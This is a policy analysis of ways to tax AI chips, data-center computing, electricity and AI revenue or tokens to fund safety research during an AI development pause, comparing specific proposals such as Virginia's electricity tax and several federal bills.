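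The tariff on chips for China is an import duty in form, but it exempts most American uses and is not refunded on re-export, so in practice it falls mainly on chips that are leaving the country. A court might call that an export tax, but Nvidia has little reason to sue, since it needs export licenses from the same government. A safety levy could avoid this legal risk by charging every chip the same low rate and refunding it on chips that are exported.

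### Charging by the chip, by performance or by price

A fixed charge per chip would be harder to administer than it looks because the law would have to define a chip. Nvidia's Blackwell processors combine two large pieces of silicon in one package, and the American company Cerebras makes a single processor from most of a silicon wafer. A $300 charge would be the same for every processor regardless of size, so designers would make bigger ones.

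According to trade data compiled by the industry lobby group CCIA in *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), the number of computer processing units that the United States imports from Mexico fell by 9 percent between 2019 and 2025, while their average value rose to three and a half times its 2019 level. Revenue from a fixed charge per machine would therefore have fallen by 9 percent, while revenue from a tax set as a percentage of the price would have roughly tripled.

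A charge based on performance avoids this, and the tariff already contains a usable measure. It multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The charge on any other chip would be its score divided by 15,800, times the charge for one H100-equivalent.

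This measure counts arithmetic but ignores memory speed, which often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model. The H200 has the same score as the H100, although its memory is about 40 percent faster. Nvidia has already designed around a similar limit. Its H20, made for China under earlier export rules, had about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed but faster memory. During a broad pause, nearly all chips would be running finished models, so designers would have good reason to make more chips like the H20. A formula that also counted memory speed would remove most of these chips' tax advantage.

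The tariff also defines a chip's speed as the highest figure its manufacturer advertises, which gives manufacturers a reason to advertise lower speeds. A seller could ship chips with some circuits switched off and unlock them later through a software update. The law would need to count everything the hardware could do, including any disabled circuits.

An upper limit also lets faster chips escape the tax. The H200 moves about 4,800 gigabytes a second to and from memory, and the tariff's band runs from 4,500 to 5,000, so a version with memory 5 percent faster would be exempt. A levy should have a minimum speed, to leave out laptops and phones, but no maximum.

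A levy set as a percentage of a chip's price needs no technical measurement and adjusts automatically as chips improve. The difficulty is deciding which sale's price to tax. Customs law has traditionally let some importers declare the price from an earlier sale in the supply chain. If TSMC charged Nvidia $6,000 for a chip that Nvidia sold for $30,000, a 1 percent levy on the first price would raise $60 instead of $300. To prevent this, the law would have to specify the designer's price to its first outside customer.

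Taxing whole servers would stop sellers from shifting the price of a chip onto the cables and software around it, but it would also cover a lot of ordinary equipment. CCIA calculates that a 25 percent tariff on chips and servers would equal a 15.6 percent tax on building a data center, which implies that about three fifths of the construction cost would be taxable.

The tariff applies to three customs codes for computers and their parts. A bare processor usually comes in under a different code, so an importer could also avoid the tariff by mounting the processor on a circuit board after it arrives. The proclamation closes a similar gap in foreign-trade zones, where companies can store and assemble goods inside the country before paying duty. Chips that enter a zone keep the tariff that applied on arrival, even if a company builds them into something else there.

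The safest design is probably to charge a percentage of the price or a fixed amount per H100-equivalent, whichever is higher. A seller who understated the price would still owe the fixed amount, and one who understated the performance would still owe the percentage.

### Chips that companies design for themselves

Google and Amazon design their own AI chips and put many of them in their own data centers, so there is often no sale to tax. Google pays suppliers to make its chips, but that payment doesn't include the profit a designer like Nvidia would add. If Google's chip costs $8,000 to make and matches an Nvidia chip that sells for $30,000, a 1 percent levy would take $80 from Google and $300 from a company that bought the Nvidia chip. The $220 difference is small compared with the chip's price, but at 17 percent it would be $3,740 per chip, and more companies would start designing their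 own.

Existing excise law partly addresses this. When a manufacturer uses a taxable product itself, the law generally treats the use as a sale and bases the tax on the price of similar products. This works well for fishing rods, which are also subject to a federal excise tax, because many companies sell them. Google's chips suit some kinds of computing better than others, so Google could argue for years about which Nvidia product is similar. The fixed charge per H100-equivalent would settle most of that argument, and in this example a charge of $300 would treat both companies alike.

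### Who pays when the seller's margin is large

When the seller earns a large profit on each chip, the seller bears a good part of the tax. Suppose an Nvidia chip costs $5,000 to make, its most profitable price is $30,000, and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. With no tax, Nvidia sells 100 chips at that price and makes a profit of $2.5 million. With a tax of $1,000 per chip, it raises the price by $500 and sells 98.

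The government collects $98,000. Customers pay about $49,000 more for the chips they still buy, and Nvidia's profit falls by $99,000. Together they lose roughly $50,000 more than the government gains, because two chips that would have earned $25,000 each go unsold. At a tenth of this tax rate, the extra loss would be about a tenth as large, which is another reason to prefer a low rate.

A shortage could shift the burden of the tax to customers. CCIA says demand for computing equipment exceeds supply. If Nvidia can already sell more chips than TSMC can make, it could add the whole tax to its price and still sell every chip it gets. A pause would probably end the shortage, and Nvidia would then have to absorb more of the tax.

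Korinek and Lockwood object to taxing the owners of compute, but they write that if its producers earn large economic rents, for instance from a monopoly, taxing those rents is an efficient way to raise revenue. A chip levy would be a crude way to do this because it would charge every producer the same percentage of each sale. It would take a little of Nvidia's rent, but could take much of the profit of a new designer earning 5 percent on each sale.

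### Smuggling

Smuggling would do limited damage to a levy on the designer's first sale, because the levy would be due wherever the chips ended up. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that Nvidia made $12 billion of deals with Megaspeed, a company under scrutiny in Washington, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. At 1 percent, Nvidia would have owed $120 million on those sales. Nvidia says it cut Megaspeed off in 2025, but Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips afterwards, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. Someone must have bought those chips from Nvidia first, and the levy would have applied to that sale too.

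Smuggling would matter much more for a levy that depended on where chips end up. Refunds for re-exported chips, exemptions for some users and charges on installed chips all require officials to know who has the chips. In November the Commerce Department began requiring licenses for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips will be diverted. Sellers and data centers must also check who owns or controls their customers, and tax officials could use the resulting records.

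Location checks could also help. A server in a known place sends a coded message to a chip and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometers away. The check can show that a chip isn't in a distant country, but not which building it is in, and it doesn't work if the chip is switched off or disconnected.

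People would also try harder to avoid a higher tax. Few buyers would risk prosecution to save $300 on a $30,000 chip under a 1 percent tax, but some might to save $5,100 under a 17 percent tax.

### What a chip levy would encourage

The stock of chips available to developers could nearly triple during a three-year pause. If the world has about 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, companies must have added about 24 million this year. If they kept buying at that pace throughout the pause and retired nothing, the stock would reach 112 million.

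A levy on chips would help by reducing purchases, but a low one would have little effect. If it cut purchases by 5 percent, the stock of chips would still reach about 108 million, and a 1 percent levy would probably cut purchases by less than 5 percent. CCIA, which opposes the wider tariffs and has no reason to understate their effect, estimates that a 25 percent rate would cost the United States about $180 billion a year in investment and output. Proportionally, a 1 percent rate would cost about $7 billion, less than 1 percent of what AI companies and their suppliers spend each year.

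A tax rate high enough to slow the build-up of chips would also shrink the research budget. If buyers stopped ordering, this tax would be the first of the four to fail. Deliveries on existing orders might bring in revenue for a few months, but only if customers didn't cancel. A finance ministry that raised $3 billion a year from chip sales would have a reason to oppose a chip halt, the only form of pause that keeps the stock of chips from growing.

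### A one-time charge on chips already installed

Governments could instead charge companies for the chips they already own, which would raise money even during a chip halt. With 40 million H100-equivalents in use, a charge of about $113 on each would raise the $4.5 billion reserve that covers the lower target for five years. The higher target would take about $1,125 each. These charges are about 0.4 and 4 percent of the price of a chip that cost $30,000 new. Owners couldn't reduce the bill by ordering fewer chips, and moving a data center abroad to save $113 a chip wouldn't be worthwhile.

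The charge would have to be higher if it covered fewer chips. If it covered only the 38 percent of computing that the five leading developers use, meeting the lower target would take about $300 per H100-equivalent. That would still be low, and universities and hospitals would not have to pay it.

Korinek and Lockwood suggest that governments take shares in AI companies instead of imposing a one-time tax, because owners tend to fear that such a tax will be repeated. Shares would be a poor way to fund research during a pause, since their value would probably fall when the pause began. The fear of repeated charges is also a smaller problem at $113 a chip than it would be for a tax on all wealth, although a second charge soon after the first would revive that fear.

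In the United States, the harder problem may be constitutional. Congress has to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, and the Supreme Court has treated taxes on owning personal property as direct. A populous state with few data centers would owe a large share of the total, so the tax per chip there could be very high. The tax on stocks of ozone-depleting chemicals avoided this problem because it applied to goods that companies held for sale or for use in making other products.

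Congress could probably get around the rule by taxing the use of chips rather than their ownership. It already charges owners of the heaviest trucks up to $550 a year for driving them on public highways. A similar charge on operating an advanced chip in a data center could apply once, when a pause began, or every year until the pause ended.

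## Can data-center computing be measured and taxed?

Data-center computing should hold up better than chip sales during a pause, but to tax it, a government would have to choose whether to count the hours that chips run, the arithmetic they do, the electricity they use or the data center's revenue. A different party holds the records for each of these measures.

| What the levy counts | Who keeps the record | What a company could misreport |
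|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | The data-center operator | How many chips it has and how many of them stood idle |
| Arithmetic operations | Software on the operator's own machines | Almost anything, since nobody outside sees the count |
| Electricity | The utility, or the operator if it generates its own | Which buildings count as data centers |
| Gross receipts | The operator's accountants, with customers' payments as a check | Sales within a corporate group, and how much of a bundled price pays for computing |

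Cloud companies already charge for rented chips by the hour, so a tax inspector could compare the seller's invoices with the customers' payments. A developer that uses its own chips has only its own logs. If it ran 100,000 chips all year and reported a fifth of them as idle, it would hide 175 million chip-hours, and an inspector would struggle to disprove this months later. The easiest fix is to assume that every installed chip runs all year and let owners claim a refund for any they can show they switched off. Inspectors would then mostly count chips, and the levy would work much like an annual charge on operating them.

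Counting operations seems fairer, since a fast chip does more work than a slow one, but chips rarely reach their advertised speed. An H100 can do about 3.6 quintillion 16-bit operations an hour at its peak. Suppose it reaches 40 percent of that in a training run and 10 percent when answering users, because it then spends more time waiting for data from memory. A tax of 1 cent per quintillion operations would collect 1.4 cents an hour from the chip during training and 0.4 cents an hour when it answered users. A broad pause that moved chips from training to answering users would therefore cut revenue from those chips by about three quarters, even if they kept running the whole time.

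Regulators use the number of computing operations to decide which models are large enough to regulate. The European Union's threshold for its strictest rules is 10^25 operations. But applying a threshold takes one estimate per model, whereas a tax would need a running count from every chip, and the operator controls the software that does the counting.

Electricity has the most trustworthy meter because the utility reads it and charges for the same units. But electricity use is only a loose measure of computing. Nvidia's B200 does about two and a half times the arithmetic of an H100 on roughly one and a half times the power, so an owner who switched to the B200 would pay about 40 percent less tax for the same computing. Total revenue wouldn't fall as long as owners kept using all the power they could get, as they do now.

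### Virginia's electricity tax

Virginia, the world's largest data-center market, has taxed operators 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour of electricity since July 2026. The state Senate had wanted to end a sales tax exemption for data-center equipment, which was worth nearly $2 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026). In June the Senate instead proposed a fee of $35 to $45 per kilowatt on the data centers' diesel generators. On June 30 the governor signed a budget that kept the exemption and replaced the fee with the electricity tax.

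The generator fee would have suited a pause better in one way, because a generator's capacity stays the same whether or not the servers are busy. But operators could have avoided some of it by installing batteries, and the Senate committee's forecast of $1.2 billion in fiscal 2028 looks optimistic. At $40 a kilowatt, charged once a year, raising that much would take 30 gigawatts of generators, several times the power that the state's data centers use.

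Under the Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), the utility adds the tax to the data center's bill. If several companies share a site, whichever one pays the utility bill owes the tax. The companies can divide the cost differently by contract, and Williams Mullen's *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026) advises operators to check whether their customer agreements do so. Operators that generate their own power must report how much they use and pay the state directly. The amount of power that utilities don't meter could grow, since some of the largest AI sites run partly on their own gas turbines.

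Scott (2026), in *New tax on data center power consumption takes effect slowly*, reports that the first collections, for July and August, came to about $26 million, while state regulators said the tax should have raised about $100 million. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, $26 million corresponds to an average load of 1.6 gigawatts. News From The States puts the industry's 2024 use at about 5 gigawatts, based on utilities' forecasts of peak demand. Late or missing payments are therefore a much more likely explanation for the shortfall than idle machines.

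Collections have since picked up. The tax brought in $66.5 million in October and $91.4 million in the four months through October (Schmidt 2026, *Virginia runs $394 million ahead of revenue forecast through October*). To reach its target of $600 million by the end of June, the state now needs about $64 million a month. October was just above that pace, but it may have included overdue payments from the summer. The Uptime Institute calculates that raising $600 million a year would require an average load of 6.2 gigawatts, nearly a quarter more than the 2024 figure, which is plausible after two years of rapid building. Still, even a tax on something that utilities already meter took several months to work properly, so a research fund should probably not count on a full first year of revenue.

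Virginia can keep at most $600 million a year and must refund anything above that to operators in proportion to what they paid. The same rule could protect a safety levy's revenue during a pause. AI might use about 175 billion kilowatt-hours a year worldwide, so a levy of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour would raise about $1.75 billion. Governments could keep $1 billion and refund the rest. If a broad pause then cut that electricity use by 40 percent, the levy would still raise $1.05 billion at the same rate. Operators would also know the most they could owe per kilowatt-hour, unlike phone companies, which don't know the highest rate they could owe to the Universal Service Fund.

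Yancey (2026), in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, warns that the tax could also give Virginia a stake in seeing more data centers built. A levy for safety research would create a smaller version of the same problem, because researchers paid from a tax on computing might hesitate to recommend that companies do less of it.

The Virginia tax expires in mid-2028. A legislative subcommittee has until December 15 to recommend ways to get more revenue from data centers (Wingfield, 2026, *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*).

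### The federal proposals

None of the federal proposals appears to have reached a vote. Representative Salinas's H.R. 10102, introduced in August, would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour at data centers with more than 1 megawatt of power capacity. Salinas projects revenue of $1.76 billion a year, which implies a tax on 176 billion kilowatt-hours. That matches Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's estimate of what US data centers used in 2023, so the projection seems to leave out growth since then. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act* (2026) would send a fifth of the money to Superfund, about $350 million a year on that projection.

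H.R. 10102 covers every large data center, including those that handle email and bank records, which makes the revenue steadier. If AI accounts for about a third of the electricity, as it seems to worldwide, and a broad pause cut AI's electricity use by 40 percent, the tax would lose only about 13 percent of its revenue. But banks and hospitals would help pay for research into a risk they did little to create.

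Senator Elizabeth Warren's energy tax is less developed. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) calls her a leading proponent of taxing the industry and lists an excise tax on data centers' energy among the ideas progressives were floating in June. She has since co-sponsored Senator Ron Wyden's bill to expand unemployment insurance. Wyden released it on October 23 with draft text for a separate data-center tax, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026).

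Wyden's tax would apply to a data center's gross receipts, its revenue before costs. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, published in August, describes a "low single-digit rate" on whoever runs the data center and can sell its services. The tax would exempt small company IT departments and small local operators, unless they sell to one of the giant cloud companies. Smaller companies would also pay less if some of their equipment dates from before 2024. If machines installed in 2023 made up a fifth of the original cost of a site's equipment, the tax on that site would fall by a fifth.

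When a company such as Google runs its own models in its own data centers, there are no receipts to tax. The white paper proposes using deemed minimum receipts, an estimate of what the computing would have sold for. The estimate is the sum of part of the cost of the buildings and machines, the year's running costs and a profit markup. The operator would pay tax on its actual receipts or the estimate, whichever is larger.

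The minimum would apply to any company with more than $25 billion of data-center assets. It would also apply to any site where one customer uses more than half the services and spends at least $2 billion a year on data centers. This would cover sites built mainly for Anthropic, which spends far more than $2 billion a year.

Epoch AI describes a one-gigawatt data center that costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. The white paper leaves the details of the minimum open, but if the formula spread the building cost over six years and added a 15 percent markup, the site's deemed receipts would be ($6.33 billion + $0.9 billion) × 1.15, or about $8.3 billion a year. A 1 percent tax would then raise about $83 million a year. If a pause left the site idle and halved its operating costs, the deemed receipts would fall by only 6 percent, while an electricity tax on the idle site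 would raise almost nothing.

This protection wouldn't last through a long chip halt. After six years, the original equipment would drop out of the formula, and without new chips to replace it, deemed receipts would fall to about $1 billion, an eighth of what they were. A longer write-off period would delay the drop but lower the tax in the early years.

Companies that design their own chips would also have a lower minimum, just as they would owe less under a levy on chip prices. The other weak point is the discount for old equipment. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) warned in its comments to Wyden that companies might expand existing sites to keep an early construction date. It also suggested spending some of the revenue on AI safety and literacy programs, which may be the closest anyone has come to requesting this kind of earmark in the debate over Wyden's tax.

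### What the taxes would cost a data center

Running at full power all year, the one-gigawatt site would use 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours and owe about $88 million under H.R. 10102. That is nearly 10 percent of its annual operating cost but only about 1 percent of its total annual cost, which includes the $38 billion spread over six years.

The 10 percent matters more during a pause because the $38 billion is already spent. The owner would almost certainly keep the machines on anyway. The site would hold about 800,000 H100-equivalents at last year's average of about 1.25 kilowatts each, including cooling. Rented at $1.50 an hour each, they would earn $10.5 billion a year. The rent would cover running costs and the tax unless it fell below about 14 cents an hour.

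Receipts taxes have drawn stronger criticism. Adam Michel of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that they ignore whether a company can afford to pay. His *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100 Percent* (2026) models a data center that cost $1 billion, takes in $220 million a year and keeps 15 percent of that, $33 million, as profit before tax. A 3 percent receipts tax would take $6.6 million, a fifth of the profit. In Santa Clara County, California, where existing taxes already take 80 percent of the profit, the receipts tax would take the rest.

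The arithmetic is right. The tax's share of profit equals the tax rate divided by the profit margin, so at a 10 percent margin it would be 30 percent. But Michel's example leaves out two things that would reduce the burden. Companies can normally deduct federal excise taxes from their taxable income, so at the 21 percent corporate rate the net cost would be about $5.2 million, or 16 percent of profit. The operator could also pass some of the tax on to customers.

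A safety levy could also be much lower than 3 percent. If all 140 billion chip-hours rented for $1.50 to $3.00 each, the world's AI data centers would take in $210 billion to $420 billion a year. A rate of 0.5 percent or less would meet the lower target and take about 3 percent of the profit in Michel's example. The higher target would need a rate of 2.4 to 4.8 percent, where the objection is serious.

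The objection is also stronger during a pause, when data centers may be earning less. If the model data center's revenue fell by 10 percent while its costs stayed the same, its profit would drop from $33 million to $11 million. The 3 percent receipts tax would still raise $5.9 million, which is more than half of that profit. A 20 percent tax on profit would raise only $2.2 million, down from $6.6 million. The receipts tax would therefore be a much safer source of money for research, but it would leave owners of struggling data centers worse off.

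Michel thinks a receipts tax could end new data-center development. Leddy reports that Scott Lincicome, also at Cato, predicts companies would build data centers even without their current subsidies because demand is strong. If Lincicome is right, a half-percent levy probably would not stop them.

### Should governments tax computing at all?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, makes the broader case against taxing computing in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*. It argues that a tax would raise the cost of using AI, especially for small firms, at a time when the Congressional Budget Office expects productivity to grow by only 1.4 percent a year. It also argues that a US tax would push investment abroad without slowing AI worldwide, and would do little to replace lost payroll taxes or prevent unemployment.

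The arguments about payroll taxes and unemployment don't apply to a levy that only has to fund research. The productivity argument does, but few small firms would change their plans if chip rents rose by about 1 percent, which is what meeting the lower target might add.

Virginia gives some evidence on whether companies would leave. Data-center companies there had long threatened to build elsewhere if they lost their tax breaks, but by 2026 other states were considering restrictions or moratoriums, according to E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*. Virginia's Senate Democrats bet that the threat was no longer credible. The risk was fairly low because companies kept a tax exemption worth about three times the most that the new tax can raise. Whether companies would move to another country is a separate question that depends partly on what other governments do.

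Brian Albrecht, the economist who writes Economic Forces, adds to the usual objection to taxing production inputs. He argues that data centers are capital, and that a tax on capital ends up reducing workers' wages when investors can easily put their money elsewhere. He also considers whether governments should subsidize computing, because the whole industry may learn something from each chip made and each new use of AI may inspire others. But he doubts that anyone could design such a subsidy well.

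The capital argument is weak for a short pause, when the chips are already paid for, but gets stronger once owners have to decide whether to replace them. Subsidizing computing would partly help the industry learn how to build more powerful models, which a government that had ordered a pause would have decided to stop for now.

Albrecht's practical objection is the hardest to answer. He asks whether taxable computing includes a chip rendering a video game, a laptop running code or a phone correcting someone's spelling. A narrow definition would let firms relabel their work to escape the tax, and a broad one would tax everything with a processor. He expects requests for exemptions for medicine, climate modeling and national security, and lobbying over each one.

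A size threshold would exempt phones and laptops. The 1 megawatt threshold in H.R. 10102 corresponds to about 800 H100-equivalents, so a developer would have to spread 100,000 of them across at least 125 sites to stay below it. A cloud service that renders video games would still pay the tax. At a rate this low, it's probably better to overtax that service slightly than to write an exemption that an AI developer could use.

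### Different rates for training and inference

Some governments might want to tax training at a higher rate than inference. The higher rate would raise little during a broad pause, but during a narrow one it could raise some money and slightly discourage the remaining experiments.

The same chips do both training and inference, so if training were taxed at a higher rate, companies would have a strong incentive to misreport it as inference. If the tax were 10 cents per chip-hour for training and 1 cent for inference, a developer that trained on 100,000 chips all year and reported it as inference would save about $79 million.

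An inspector inside the data center could often tell training from inference. In a conventional training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange data and their power use rises and falls together, while inference tends to follow customers' working hours. But much of modern training looks like inference. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to favor the better ones. Producing the answers can take most of the computing. Developers also use finished models to write training data for new ones. A tax official who saw only a company's returns could not distinguish this computing from the computing that serves customers.

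A lower rate or an exemption for safety research would invite the same relabeling. Governments that didn't want the levy to burden safety researchers could give them slightly larger grants instead.

A single tax rate for all computing seems best because companies obeying the pause would have no tax reason to mislabel their work. The records that inspectors use to check on the pause would then contain fewer false entries. A developer secretly training a frontier model would still lie about it to hide the violation.

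### Could tax records help verify a pause?

Tax records would be a good source on where large data centers are and who runs them. H.R. 10102 would in effect create a national list of sites above 1 megawatt, and Public Citizen wants smaller operators to register with the IRS too. Monthly electricity records could also help enforce a chip halt. If a site's power use jumped by 50 megawatts and stayed there, inspectors would have good reason to visit and check for new machines.

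The records would be much less useful for detecting a secret training run. If a developer used 100,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days at 1.25 kilowatts each, the run would need 270 million kilowatt-hours, about 12 percent of what a one-gigawatt site uses in that time. If the chips had been idle, the increase would show up on the meter, although a heat wave or a surge in customers might also explain part of it. If the developer instead diverted the chips from customers, total power use would hardly change.

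Inspectors would do better to compare a site's electricity use with the number of tokens its customers bought than to rely on either record alone. They could then ask the operator to explain any large gap. This would catch a careless cheat, but a careful one could attribute the gap to free users, internal testing or an inefficient model. Inspectors would probably still need access to the data center, and the tax records would mainly help them decide which ones to visit.

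Sharing the records would also take new legislation, because US law generally bars the IRS from giving companies' tax returns to other agencies unless Congress has made an exception. If a pause depended on an international agreement, foreign inspectors would want the figures too, and developers would object that monthly power use at each site reveals a lot about their business. Congress could avoid some of these problems by having the Energy Department collect the meter readings separately and pass them to both the tax authorities and the inspectors.

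## Should the levy fall on AI revenue or on tokens?

Developers already keep billing records, which a levy on AI sales could rely on. A government could charge a fixed amount per token, a percentage of the token price, or a percentage of everything a company earns from AI. Ramzanali lists token taxes and revenue taxes as separate options, and the choice would matter a lot in a long pause.

### Fixed charges and falling prices

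A charge of 50 cents per million tokens raises the same amount as a 5 percent levy on revenue when tokens sell for $10 per million. If the price falls to $1, the levy raises only 5 cents per million tokens, while the charge still raises 50.

| Price of a million tokens | Fixed charge of 50 cents, as a share of the price | What a 5 percent levy raises |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1% | $2.50 |
| $10 | 5% | 50 cents |
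| $1 | 50% | 5 cents |
| 5 cents | 1,000% | a quarter of a cent |

The first two prices are what Anthropic charges for output from Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5. The last is what a $10 price would become after one year of the 200-fold annual decline that David Friedman, a critic of token taxes, describes in a post summarized in The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026). A broad pause would probably slow the decline, but even a tenfold fall would make a 50-cent charge very heavy. The charge is also lightest on the most capable models, when a levy that pays for research into their successors should be heaviest on them.

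The investor Mark Cuban proposed a federal tax on AI tokens in May. Digital Today reported that it would be less than 50 cents per million tokens and would apply only to commercial providers. TodayOnChain's *Shark Tank Billionaire Mark Cuban Proposes Federal AI Token Tax* gives the expected yield as $10 billion a year, which Cuban would use to reduce the federal debt. Raising that much at the full 50 cents would require taxing 20 quadrillion tokens a year. At an average price of $10 per million, customers would spend $200 billion on those tokens, about as much as all generative AI now earns, and the tax would equal 5 percent of their spending. The average price is probably well below $10, because developers charge much less for the text a customer sends in than for the text a model writes, so the tax would probably take a larger share.

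It's easy to get the size of a per-token charge badly wrong. Mallory McMorrow, who was running for the Senate in Michigan, described a fee of a fraction of a cent per token. A hundredth of a cent per token would be $100 per million tokens, ten times the price of Sonnet's output. Cuban's maximum is $0.50 per million tokens.

Token counts also vary between languages. Friedman points out that the same content takes two to three times as many tokens in Mandarin as in English, and 10 to 15 times as many in some less common languages. If the token levy on an English text were 50 cents, the levy on the same text in one of those languages could be $5 or more. Speakers of these languages already pay more because developers bill by the token, but a percentage levy would at least take the same share of everyone's bill.

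A levy set as a percentage of the token price only works when customers pay by the token. Many people instead pay a monthly subscription or use a chatbot for free. A levy on revenue covers subscriptions without anyone counting tokens, but it collects nothing from free use.

### H.R. 10044 and the higher of two taxes

Representative Greg Casar's H.R. 10044, the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, would use both tax bases. A summary by the legislation tracker PRIA, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, describes an annual tax on companies that develop large general-purpose models, sell access to them or modify them. Each company would pay the larger of 2 percent of the fair market value of the tokens it processed and 3 percent of what it earned from AI services, including certain dealings with affiliates.

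The levy is larger when calculated on tokens only if their market value is more than one and a half times the developer's AI revenue. A developer that earned $1 billion from AI would owe $30 million on its revenue. If use by its free users and heaviest subscribers raised the market value of its tokens to $2 billion, it would owe $40 million instead.

The same rule limits avoidance within a corporate group. If a company's model division supplied its search division with tokens worth $1 billion but charged only $100 million for them, the revenue calculation would produce a levy of $3 million. The token calculation would produce $20 million, two thirds of what the company would owe if it charged the full $1 billion. Officials would still have to decide what the tokens were worth, which is difficult when the company sells the model to nobody else.

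In a New York Times interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, Casar gave a different reason for the double calculation: to stop companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token. With a fixed charge per token, a developer could halve its bill by making each token twice as long. But H.R. 10044 taxes the value of the tokens, and if each token covers twice as much text, its market price should roughly double too. The revenue calculation is more useful against disputes about value. Casar (2026), in *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, had earlier suggested also measuring the computing behind the tokens as a safeguard.

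Two other provisions would suit a safety levy badly. The Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency, and a government might well declare one when it ordered a pause, so the levy could disappear just when researchers needed it. The tax would also not apply to transactions until a year after enactment, so a government that copied this delay would have to pass the levy well before a pause or find other money for the first year.

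### Amodei's 3 percent and Schatz's revenue tax

Amodei's proposed 3 percent levy on revenue from model use is simpler than the Casar bill. Osmonbekov quotes him calling it a "reasonable solution to the problem" of AI unemployment, though it isn't in his economic interest. On $200 billion of revenue it would raise $6 billion, or between $4.2 billion and $5.4 billion if companies avoided 10 to 30 percent of it. Anthropic, which Amodei heads, would alone owe about $2 billion a year at its third-quarter sales. That is twice the lower target of $1 billion, so a research fund of that size would need a much lower rate.

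Senator Brian Schatz was planning a "progressive non-deductible excise tax" on AI companies' revenue, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026). The money would pay for retraining workers and for their living costs and health benefits. Companies couldn't subtract the tax from their taxable income. With a corporate tax rate of 21 percent, a non-deductible 3 percent tax costs a profitable company as much as a deductible 3.8 percent tax.

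"Progressive" means that larger companies would pay higher rates. This fits the principle that those who create a risk should pay for it, because the biggest sellers of AI are mostly the companies that trained the frontier models. But progressive rates also make the yield less steady. Schatz's office gave no rates, but if the tax were 1 percent on revenue between $1 billion and $20 billion and 2 percent above that, a company with $68 billion in revenue would owe $1.15 billion. If its revenue fell by 41 percent to $40 billion, its tax would fall by nearly half, to $590 million. A single low rate above an exemption for small firms is probably better for a research budget.

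Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has suggested the highest rate of the group, a 10 percent surcharge on token charges. His proposal is also the closest to a reserve for a pause, because he would start collecting now, hold the money for displaced workers and decide how to spend it later, according to The AI Daily Brief. A safety fund could work the same way at a much lower rate. Half a percent of $200 billion is $1 billion a year before avoidance, so the $4.5 billion reserve would take about five to six and a half years to build, depending on how much avoidance there is.

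### Could the rate rise with the length of a pause?

Under H.R. 10044, the rates would rise with unemployment, starting at 2 and 3 percent when the U-4 measure is 5 percent or less. U-4 counts unemployed people plus those who have given up looking because they think there are no jobs. Casar compares this to the quarterly rate changes of the Universal Service Fund.

A law could tie the rate to the length of a pause in the same way. This would suit safety research, which can't absorb a large sum at once because laboratories need time to hire and train people. A levy might aim for $1 billion in the first year of a pause, $2 billion in the second and $3 billion in the third. If revenue were $200 billion a year and 10 percent of it escaped the levy, the rates would be about 0.6, 1.1 and 1.7 percent.

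The law should fix the yearly sums and adjust the rate to raise them, because a laboratory couldn't plan around the range of funding that preset rates might produce. A rate that started at 0.5 percent and rose by half a percentage point each year would raise $3.9 billion in the third year if AI revenue grew by 20 percent a year, but only $1.7 billion if revenue shrank by 20 percent a year.

A rising rate would also give AI companies a stronger reason each year to lobby for the end of the pause. At these rates, that incentive is small compared with what they lose by not training new models, but a steep schedule would be a bad idea because it would strengthen the incentive. Customers might try to avoid each increase by prepaying for next year's tokens, but the law could prevent that by charging the rate in force when the developer delivers the tokens.

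Officials would also have to agree on whether a pause was happening. This would be harder than tracking unemployment, which has an official monthly figure, because a pause could start narrow, become broad and then end for some developers before others. Schatz planned a second bill, separate from the revenue tax, that would trigger a government response only after unemployment had been above 5.5 percent for two quarters. A similar waiting period would keep the rate from changing every time the rules did.

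### When AI is part of another product

The $200 billion estimate of generative AI revenue mostly covers products that people recognize as AI. Many companies add a model to something they already sell, which makes it unclear how much of the price counts as AI revenue.

Office software is the simplest case. If a company sells its software for $20 a month without AI features and $30 with them, the AI revenue is $10. But the company could raise the price of the plain version to $29, or stop selling it. Tax officials would then have to rely on old prices, which would become less useful every year.

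Search and advertising are much harder. If a search engine wrote a trillion 1,000-token AI answers a year, the tokens would be worth $1 billion at $1 per million, and H.R. 10044's 2 percent would raise $20 million. If the advertisements beside those answers earned $50 billion and the law counted all of it as AI revenue, the 3 percent tax would raise $1.5 billion, 75 times as much. Most of that advertising would probably have existed without the AI answers, so the token value seems much closer to a fair figure. But a tax on tokens would miss many of the systems that choose which advertisements people see, because they aren't large general-purpose models and sell no tokens.

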